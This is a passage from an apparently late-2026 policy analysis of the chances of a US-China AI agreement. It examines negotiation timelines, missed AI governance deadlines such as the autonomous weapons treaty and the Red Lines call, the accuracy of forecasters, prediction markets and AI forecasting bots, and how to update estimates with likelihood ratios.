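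Suppose the race could also end in a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000 points. The leader should prefer a tie only if the chance of this is above 5.5%. If faster progress doubles both the prize for winning and the penalty for losing, the leader's threshold rises to 11%. Faster progress therefore helps an agreement only if it raises the perceived risk of catastrophe by more than it raises the stakes of the race. The points are arbitrary, but the calculation shows how the decision depends on the perceived chance of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%, according to Pringle. A president who believed a figure near 10% and one who thought it was nonsense could both reason consistently and reach opposite decisions.

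The other objection is that fast progress leaves less time to negotiate. Whether there is enough time depends on when leaders become alarmed, how long talks take and how soon an agreement would stop being useful. Two 2023 reports tried to estimate these.

### The risk awareness moment

Oliver Guest's analysis of prospects for AI safety agreements introduced the idea of a "risk awareness moment". This is the point after which a group, such as officials or the public, is so worried about extreme risks from AI that "extreme measures to reduce these risks become possible, though not inevitable". Guest preferred this to the more common term "warning shot" because the concern doesn't have to come from one dramatic event. It could grow gradually, or follow a speech by an influential person.

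Guest considered an agreement that would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with dangerous goals, and would include strict verification. Guest thought it about 90% likely that such a deal would first require a risk awareness moment among policy elites in the US, China or both, and about 60% likely that it would also require one among the public in at least one of the two countries. One frightened country might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining. For example, Washington could offer to relax its chip controls. Guest also gave a 70% chance that Chinese elites would become alarmed within a year of American ones.

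Guest gave serious negotiations a 40% chance even if elites and the public in both countries were already alarmed and at least ten experienced people worked full time to promote the agreement. Guest reached that figure by multiplying a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree informally on what they wanted by a 70% chance that they would then negotiate seriously with China. Guest defined serious negotiations as ones that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe or a point of no return came first.

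Guest did not estimate when leaders would become alarmed or how long they would then have. The report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to fill this gap. Its model comes down to one condition:

alarm + negotiation + oversight < deadline

The first term is the time until policy elites become alarmed. The next two are the times needed to negotiate an agreement and to put oversight into practice. The deadline is the time until an agreement would no longer help, for example because someone has already built the kind of AI it was meant to prevent.

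The Bristol author considered only policy elites, partly because researchers disagree about how much ordinary people influence American policy. The report gave a 44% chance that American elites were already having their risk awareness moment in 2023, and 54% or 57% for Chinese elites (it contains both figures). Its 60% chance of alarm by 2026 applied only if they weren't already having one. The author also thought setting up oversight might take one to three months with enough preparation, instead of six to twelve.

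The report took its deadline from a review of forecasts of transformative AI, which it defined as AI that could raise world economic growth above 20% a year. The review's median was 2045, with a 10% chance by 2025. If negotiations took Guest's four years, an alarm in 2026 would lead to a working agreement by about 2031, well before the median. The author therefore concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of enough time.

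The deadline now looks like the weakest part of the estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which would leave about two years even if leaders became alarmed today. Guest's range of two to eight years from alarm to signature was roughly lognormal, so it's possible to work out what difference the deadline makes. The table allows six months for oversight and uses Guest's 40% for the chance of serious negotiations:

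| Years from alarm to deadline | Chance that serious negotiations finish in time | Chance of an agreement in time, given alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 13% | 5% |
| 5 | 61% | 24% |
| 8 | 93% | 37% |

These figures assume that the alarm has already happened, which is doubtful in Washington. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has taken a more measured tone and said that AI must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Pringle. With less than a month of 2026 left, the Bristol report's 60% forecast seems to be failing for the American leadership, though no one defined what would count as a risk awareness moment, so this is open to dispute.

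With a 30% chance that both countries became alarmed by the end of 2027, the chance of an agreement in time would be about 7% if five years remained after that, and under 2% if three years remained. The two extra years would multiply the chance of an agreement by more than three, while raising the chance of serious negotiations from 40% to 100% would multiply it by only two and a half.

Guest similarly concluded that if time is short, the response should be either to gain time or to prepare so that the talks can go faster. A voluntary slowdown by AI companies would be one way to gain time, though it could also delay the alarm.

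## How expectations since 2015 turned out

The Bristol report predicted alarm by 2026, and the year is almost over. Several other expectations about AI governance also had deadlines that have passed or soon will. Some of these expectations included a number, but the best-known ones weren't forecasts.

When a UN secretary-general asks for a treaty by 2026, he or she is setting a deadline for negotiators. An official can privately think there is a one in ten chance of meeting it and still name the date, because talks without a deadline tend to drag on. Campaigners' demands are even less like predictions, since few people start a petition for something they expect to happen anyway. Counting missed deadlines and unmet demands as failed forecasts makes people seem much more naive about AI treaties than they were.

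| Kind | Expectation | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | About six of ten top AI companies pledge not to develop autonomous weapons | 2018 | Two did |
| Forecast | 15% chance that the US requires reports on large training runs by 2026 | Spring 2023 | It did so in October 2023, then stopped in January 2025 |
| Forecast | 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | Spring 2023 | Arguably yes, in May 2024 |
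| Forecast | 1% chance that the US and China are parties to an AI treaty by January 2025 | October 2024 | No treaty |
| Official target | Decisions on AI governance at a UN summit in September 2024 | July 2023 | Governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue |
| Official target | A binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 | July 2023 | No treaty, and drafting will run until 2028 |
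| Official target | Two more AI summits, six months and a year after the first | November 2023 | Seoul after more than six months, Paris after 15 |
| Demand | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models | March 2023 | No pause |
| Demand | An agreement on AI "red lines" by the end of 2026 | September 2025 | None, with less than four weeks left |

### Autonomous weapons

In July 2015, AI researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control", in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). More than 34,000 people have signed it. The letter gives no date for a ban. Its only timed prediction, that such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", was correct. When diplomats met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss new rules, alarm was growing over the use of such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan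 and the Middle East, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that states can extend with protocols on particular weapons. A group of government experts has met to discuss autonomous weapons since 2016, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore international studies school that observes the talks. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block one. After the talks failed in 2021, Fortune (2021) quoted a call for the 60 or so countries that wanted a ban to start a parallel process elsewhere.

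In a July 2023 policy brief, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres set a 2026 deadline for states to conclude a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. It would ban weapons that work without human control and can't comply with the laws of war, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. That October, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) repeated the deadline in a joint appeal (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

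The CCW's plans were much more modest. In 2023, its members gave the expert group until 2026 to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. The group had to do this "without prejudging its nature", according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Guterres wanted a finished treaty in the same year that the only official negotiating forum was due to finish listing what a treaty might contain. Someone who read both documents in 2023 could have given his deadline a very low probability from those alone.

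In August 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that states would need to negotiate in a new forum to meet the deadline. This was a demand, but it also implied a forecast that they would miss the deadline if they stayed in the CCW. States stayed in the CCW and missed the deadline. In October 2025, RSIS still saw "a long road ahead" to a binding instrument, although Guterres had repeated his date that year in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*.

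### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The year's last chance was the CCW's review conference from November 16 to 20. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. On October 29, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for moving to negotiations on an instrument, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

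The majority was smaller for binding rules. At the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The gap between 163 and 98 is partly because many UN members don't belong to the CCW. The General Assembly text also asked only for "an instrument", which a country could support without wanting a treaty.

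Schialer's proposal started the week with majority support and then lost most of its content. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the final night:

| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements |
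| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. JURIST reported that Russia argued existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and that the United States preferred voluntary norms. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it is binding.

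The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. The CCW has made progress, because drafting an instrument goes further than listing its possible elements. But a text could now come at least two years later than Guterres wanted, and the United States or Russia can still stop it from becoming a treaty.

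In the staged model's terms, the wait for formal talks on autonomous weapons has lasted ten years and is arguably not over. The worked example for frontier AI assumed that talks begin at a rate of 0.15 a year. At that rate, a wait of ten years or more would happen only about 22% of the time. The wait on autonomous weapons is therefore evidence that 0.15 is too high, but only mild evidence, because two governments that want a deal with each other don't need the consent of 126 others.

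### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Guterres backed the idea of a similar watchdog in June. In a vaguer policy brief in July, he told states to consider the experience of the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and mentioned the "possible creation of a new global body".

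None of these statements included a date, so they can't be scored. Forecasters did give dates. In June 2025, the Manifold market *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* showed a 66% chance that a body modelled on the IAEA would be in legal force before May 31, 2027. The members wouldn't have to include the United States or China, which makes the condition easier to meet, but governments would still have to write a treaty and bring it into force.

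That market has almost six months left, and no negotiations on such a body are under way. Even the Montreal Protocol and the landmine treaty, the two quickest of the eight negotiations compared, took more than a year from signature to entry into force. The 66% estimate was probably far too high. Metaculus forecasters were less optimistic about their own version of the question, and their forecast has fallen from 50% to 42%.

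Of the three organisations in Guterres's brief, the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the aviation body sets technical standards, and the climate panel summarises research. What governments later created for AI resembles the climate panel, which requires the least of them.

### The UN panel and the summit series

In July 2023, Guterres told the Security Council that the Summit of the Future, due in September 2024, would be an "ideal opportunity for decisions" on AI governance and related issues, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. At the summit, governments did agree to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025.

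The assembly had appointed the panel's 40 members by March 2026, although the United States objected that the mandate was too broad, according to *Global AI Governance Framework Emerges Despite U.S. Opposition* (2026). American opposition couldn't stop the panel because it only writes reports. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) expressed hope that the new bodies would produce norms, but noted that they can't properly enforce an agenda.

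The summit series has also kept roughly to its timetable. When Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea agreed to co-host another within six months, and France agreed to host one after a year. The Seoul summit was a few weeks late and the Paris summit three months late. New Delhi hosted the next one in February 2026. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that it led to another declaration and an announcement of future hosts.

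Support for the summit declarations varied more than the timing of the summits. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union supported the Bletchley Declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, according to the reference page *International AI Safety Summits*.

The first summit also shows how much a forecaster's score depends on the question. A forecaster who predicted a declaration at Bletchley would have been right. But on Metaculus, 43 forecasters predicted whether top institutions at the summit would make "concrete and meaningful commitments" to advance AI safety, and that question (*Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit*) resolved no.

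### The Red Lines call

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons. They also wanted the agreement to have robust enforcement.

This gave governments about 15 months. Only two of the six finished treaties compared earlier went from the start of talks to signature in less time, and no government had started talks on red lines. In the staged model, the chance of success was practically zero. The signatories may well have known this and chosen the date to show how urgent they thought the problem was.

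Since then, the closest governments have come to a red line is the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, that humans should take part in major military decisions. It has no published text or enforcement, so it would fail the campaign's test even if both governments confirmed it.

In an earlier statement, from November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi came closer to one of the proposed red lines by affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Guterres had raised the same subject in his remarks on the Summit of the Future, held two months before. The statement isn't binding, and neither country had to change anything it was doing.

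A letter in March 2023 called on AI companies to pause immediately for six months. It had more than 25,000 signatures within five weeks, but no leading company paused. Signatures seem to be a poor guide to what companies or governments will do.

### Where progress beat the forecasts

The clearest surprise in the table is President Biden's reporting rule, which participants in the AI Pathways workshop had thought unlikely. The rule was binding on companies, but it required only an order from one president.

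According to Metaculus, the same workshop gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would issue a joint statement before 2027 committing them to constrain AI development or deployment. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This arguably met the condition more than two years before the deadline. A strict judge might disagree because each company sets its own thresholds, so the promise may never constrain anyone.

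Forecasters have also been too optimistic about companies. Anthony (2018), in *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge*, asked Metaculus users how many of the ten would promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The 96 forecasters expected about six, but two made the promise. On another Metaculus question, *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?*, 15 forecasters gave a 17% chance that it would, and it did not.

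Companies were also slow to endorse the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, published in October 2023. RyanBeck asked on Metaculus how many of the developers that had published safety policies before the Bletchley summit would say before 2025 that they intended to follow the code, and only one did. In February 2025, weeks after the question's deadline, several large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pledged to report on how they apply the code. A forecaster could therefore have understood the companies well and still got the number wrong.

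The 1% forecast of a US-Chinese treaty by January 2025 was right, as was the 1% that Metaculus users gave on the separate question about signing, but both were too easy to be very informative.

### Declarations on time, binding limits late

These cases suggest that declarations and forums tend to arrive roughly on time, while binding limits do not. Every AI summit so far has produced a text, and the UN created its panel and dialogue without much delay.

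This is partly because a summit has a fixed date, and officials can keep weakening the text until enough countries accept it. The Geneva conference ended only a few hours late, with an agreed document, because the majority gave up the words "protocol", "prohibitions" and "negotiate". Supporters of a treaty can't weaken it indefinitely, because they want it for its obligations, so they have to accept a delay instead.

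The pattern is weaker outside governments. The professional society took no position, and most of the companies in the 2018 question made no pledge. All but one of the developers in the G7 question missed the deadline. This happened even though none of these steps would have been legally binding.

Some binding rules are also exceptions. The Council of Europe finished its AI convention about half a year behind schedule, which is quick for a treaty, and Biden's reporting rule was early. Neither did much to restrict frontier AI. Timing may therefore depend less on legal force than on how much governments and companies have to give up. They would act on time when they lose little, and delay when they would lose a weapon, a lead or a product. This explanation fits more of the cases, but it is easy to abuse, because anyone can decide after an agreement arrives on time that it must have required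 little.

The evidence on costly limits is also weaker than it looks. The table lists four that failed to arrive: the autonomous weapons treaty, the red lines, the six-month pause and the US-Chinese treaty. If such limits arrived on time in one case out of five, four misses in a row would happen 41% of the time. That calculation assumes the four cases are independent, but American opposition counted against at least three of them. Only the autonomous weapons treaty was the subject of official talks.

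People also remember ambitious deadlines better than modest ones, so lists like this one contain too many dramatic failures. A fair test would start with every AI governance question that anyone registered in advance, including routine ones such as whether a working group would meet.

### Whether 2026 was different

The year's one surprise on the cooperative side was that the United States and China published plans for an AI dialogue and incident channel two days after Trump had played down the prospect of AI guardrails. The US government had objected to the UN's scientific panel but was willing to make a small commitment directly to China. However, the channel is a forum, and forums had already been arriving when expected.

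The two most prominent deadlines for binding limits, one for autonomous weapons and one for red lines, both fell in 2026, and governments are missing both. This should change a forecast only slightly, because few well-informed people expected governments to meet them. Suppose there was a 10% chance of meeting one of these deadlines if governments were open to binding limits, and a 1% chance if they weren't. A forecaster who thought it 30% likely that governments were open to them should lower that to about 28% after the miss.

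Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" at the Geneva conference is more informative than the missed deadline, because the consensus rule would have let Russia veto any treaty that came out of the talks.

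## How accurate forecasts of diplomatic outcomes are

The record on AI governance is too short to show how well forecasters predict treaties, but researchers have tested political forecasters on thousands of other questions. These tests suggest that good forecasters predict outcomes several months ahead fairly well, and a decade or more ahead only on some slow-moving subjects.

### Tetlock's studies of expert judgement

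Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. In his Expert Political Judgment project, specialists gave probabilities for events up to five years ahead. They struggled to beat experts from other fields. On leadership turnover, policy changes and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a simple rule that assumed past rates would continue. Reviewers often exaggerated how badly the specialists did, and Tetlock and colleagues deny that the project showed experts to be no better than random guessing.

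A few of the project's questions covered much longer periods, and the researchers could not score them until 2022. Groups of 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. They spent about a minute on each country.

The table compares their Brier scores (lower is better) with those of a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change. The rule had an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known those rates in advance.

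| Subject and horizon | How often it happened | Average-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

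Scores are worse for longer forecasts partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, so comparing each score with the rule's is fairer. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the rule's at five and ten years, but only 12% lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still only half the rule's at 25 years.

That success rests on three countries, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, attributes the good results to easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

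An AI treaty could resemble either a nuclear weapons programme or a border change. A weapons programme takes years and leaves evidence that specialists can interpret, and a verified cap on training would also need years of visible talks and technical preparation. A quick deal between two presidents is more like a border change, which specialists had no advantage in forecasting.

Tetlock's team also checked whether each person's forecasts for different periods were consistent. If the yearly risk stays constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance in five years should give it 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Most people whose first number was 10% or more raised it too little for the later periods. The Metaculus forecasts that the United States and China will both be parties to an AI treaty also rise less over time than a constant yearly chance would imply. Part of the apparent fall in the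 yearly chance after 2030 may therefore come from forecasters staying too close to their first answer.

### Tournaments and markets

Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people predicted hundreds of geopolitical events, and over three years their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. Brief training in probability and working in teams both helped. The organisers put the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, the original superforecasters, into elite teams, which did better still.

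Forecasts in the tournament became more accurate as events came closer and more information arrived. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, so its results are weak evidence of how accurately people can forecast a treaty in 2035.

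In October 2026, Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University released a much larger study, covering about a million resolved questions and contracts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events that these platforms gave a p% chance happened about p% of the time (Tabarrok 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*). The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, also reports that the probabilities were well calibrated early on, when information was still scarce.

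The platforms' errors differed by subject, which the average doesn't show. Their probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections, according to the Israeli science site Hayadan. An AI treaty involves both international relations and technology, so forecasts of one may also be too high. One likely reason for the overestimates is that people write questions about a deal when it is in the news, and most deals in the news don't happen on time.

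Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is a poor standard for judging forecasts. This objection applies strongly to treaties, because a market could be well calibrated just by giving every proposal the same low chance.

Nobody seems to have published separate accuracy scores for forecasts of treaties, ceasefires or summits. Researchers usually treat geopolitical events as one group. *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, by Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, does this for a real-money market that ran in 2023 and 2024. A scheduled summit is probably much easier to forecast than a ceasefire, so a single average for both would be of little use.

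Evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more is thin because many of them are too vague to score. Even a forecast with a precise number can be hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, but the forecast gave no range or probability, so it's unclear whether it was a success.

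### Why rare events are hard to score

Suppose one forecaster always gives a treaty a 2% chance and another always gives 10%. The second thinks treaties are five times as likely, but on a handful of questions that resolve no, both get excellent Brier scores:

| Results | Always 2% | Always 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 questions, all no | 0.0004 | 0.010 |
| 5 questions, one yes | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| 20 questions, one yes | 0.048 | 0.050 |
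| 100 questions, two yes | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 100 questions, ten yes | 0.096 | 0.090 |

A run of five no resolutions is only about 1.5 times as likely if the true rate of yes resolutions is 2% as it is if the rate is 10%. It would take a run of 36 to be 20 times as likely at the lower rate.

If some of the questions resolve yes, the test takes even longer. Suppose one of the two forecasters is right about the true rate, and a judge wants no more than a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. The judge needs 89 independent questions, and should pick the 10% forecaster if at least five of them resolve yes. At ten questions a year, this would take nine years.

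A single event can also reverse a ranking. In 1997, the proliferation specialists in Tetlock's study gave nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, while the others gave it 13%. The specialists scored better because no nuclear war happened. If one had, their Brier score for nuclear war would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for forecasts of catastrophes, where the penalty is −ln(p) if an event with forecast probability p happens. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a penalty of 6.9, and one who gave it 2% gets 3.9. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.960. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to call a treaty nearly impossible, but it can't make up for having too few questions.

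### Overpriced long shots

Prediction markets tend to overprice unlikely events. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) estimated a calibration slope for Kalshi and Polymarket, which is 1 when prices match the true chances and higher when prices are too close to 50%. For sports markets, the slope was between 0.9 and 1.1 in the last two days, but 1.74 when more than a month remained. The slope also rose at long horizons for every other subject.

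In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. The usual way to apply a slope is to raise the odds to that power. A price of 10% means odds of 9 to 1 against. A slope of 1.74 changes those odds to about 46 to 1, so the true chance would be about 2%. With a slope of 1.19, it would be about 7%.

This is consistent with the Tel Aviv study, because most of its million questions probably had short deadlines, and prices are most accurate shortly before a market closes.

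Traders' reluctance to lock up money for years for a small profit explains some of the bias. It can't explain all of it, because Metaculus forecasters stake no money and seem to make a similar mistake. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?* grouped Metaculus predictions into bands of five percentage points and found that forecasters gave very unlikely events too high a chance and nearly certain ones too low a chance. People generally give small probabilities too much weight, and vivid stories about a treaty probably make this worse.

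### When a few leaders decide

Pollsters can sample the opinions of the millions of voters who decide an election, but a US-Chinese treaty depends on two presidents and a few advisers, who can change their minds within hours. Useful information about a treaty may therefore become public only at the last moment. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) reports a major spike in bets on the war an hour before President Trump's strikes began. Even if those traders knew something, a forecast that improves only an hour before an event comes too late to help people plan for it.

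Officials have more information than the public but may not use it well. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to expecting things that did not happen, so an unnamed official's claim that a deal is close is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' answers.

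When the same leaders decide many outcomes, questions about those outcomes are also not independent tests. Ten questions about US-Chinese AI diplomacy might all resolve "no" because one president dislikes guardrails. If the correlation between every pair of questions were 0.5, the ten would carry about as much information as two independent ones, and adding hundreds more would hardly help. Questions about these two governments alone could then never provide as much information as the 89 independent questions the test needs.

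### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as the best people. They took the top two places in the 2026 summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that on August 20 a bot was already first and bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, one of the competing bots had come 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

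Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished the summer 2026 round 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the individual ranking, four professionals still beat every bot.

AI forecasting systems are usually ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave an estimate of 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have made the same mistake, and nobody will know until 2040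 whether any was right.

Another comparison finds AI systems about as accurate as superforecasters, but its human forecasts date from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that one system had ranked above superforecasters for the first time on questions from prediction platforms. A critique, *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on this benchmark demonstrably beat the market price they were shown, and that 442 did worse. An AI system that mostly repeats the price it is given will add little to a Metaculus treaty forecast from 22 people.

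Many treaty forecasts also depend on a condition, such as an AI catastrophe or better diplomatic relations. About a year ago, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), experts from the institute thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually. The institute expects a new benchmark to measure the gap within a few months.

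The institute is also testing whether AI can forecast cause and effect, using Freeciv, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what the change caused. They can't replay real events to test whether Washington and Beijing would still have set up an incident channel without the 2026 Hugging Face break-in.

For the real world, Alexander describes a partial substitute, which is to make a separate forecast for each combination of the variables that might matter. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. For a treaty, the variables could include the state of US-Chinese relations, whether there was a recent accident, and how fast AI is advancing. At least one company already tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works.

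### Treaty forecasts that rest on AI timelines

Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. As an example, Alexander cites the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

AI forecasts have erred in the same direction each year, which makes the errors hard to dismiss. Some experts still doubt that forecasters have a real problem, because a single year of fast AI progress can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. A long list of misses may therefore amount to only a few independent errors.

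This mistake affects treaty forecasts more when the chance of a treaty depends strongly on AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gives alarming AI a 40% chance of arriving before 2030, when the right figure is 80%. The forecaster gives a treaty a 20% chance if such AI arrives and a 4% chance if it doesn't. Correcting the 40% estimate to 80% raises the treaty forecast from about 10% to 17%. But if alarming AI mostly makes governments race, so that a treaty has only a 6% chance after it arrives, the same correction raises the forecast only from 4.8% to 5.6%.

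So far the second case looks closer to the truth. AI advanced faster than forecasters expected in both 2025 and 2026, yet Metaculus users pushed back their forecast dates for a treaty during 2025, and the two governments have not opened talks on limits. Faster AI progress should therefore raise the estimated probability of a treaty somewhat, but by much less than it shortens AI timelines.

### How to read a figure such as 16%

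In October 2025, Metaculus forecast a 16% chance that both countries would be parties to a treaty before 2030, which comes to about 12% after adjusting for the date. Applying the two slopes from Kalshi's political markets would reduce that to between 3% and 9%. This correction is rough, because Metaculus isn't a market and its forecasters may be less biased than Kalshi's traders.

With so few forecasters, chance could also have pushed the estimate up or down. The forecasters may underestimate how soon AI will alarm governments, which is a reason not to lower their estimate too much. A range of about 3% to 15% seems reasonable. The question counts a treaty that only sets up monitoring of AI development, so the range for a binding limit on frontier AI should be lower.

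The base rate is most useful for working out what the forecasters must be assuming. In the staged model, a figure near 12% requires talks that take one year and an agreement that becomes binding when signed. Whether those conditions are plausible depends on the Senate and the two presidents.

The outcome will do little to show which forecast was more accurate. If there is no treaty by 2030, that result will have had a probability of 96% under a 4% forecast and 84% under a 16% forecast, a ratio of only 1.14.

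## Which events should change the estimate

Forecasters would learn very little from waiting four years and seeing no treaty by 2030. They can learn more, and sooner, from signposts, which are observable events that are more likely, or less likely, if an agreement is coming. A limit on frontier AI would need a mandate for talks, a text and some way to check compliance, and most of these would probably become visible before any leader signed.

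### Odds and likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a signpost is the probability of seeing it if an agreement is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if no agreement is coming. To update an estimate, convert it to odds and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An estimate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If an event is three times as likely when an agreement is coming as when one is not, its occurrence raises the odds to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

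Counting imaginary futures gives the same answer. Suppose that out of 100 futures, 10 lead to an agreement and 90 don't. If the signpost appears in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, it appears in 6 futures that lead to an agreement and 18 that don't. An agreement therefore follows in 6 of the 24 futures with the signpost, or a quarter.

Many events that look like progress are likely whether or not an agreement is coming, so the estimate should change more when they fail to happen than when they happen. Suppose there is a 95% chance of another summit statement on AI if an agreement is coming, and a 90% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, and a statement would raise a 10% estimate to only 10.5%. If the summit produced no statement, the ratio would be 5% divided by 10%, or 0.5, and the estimate would fall to about 5%.

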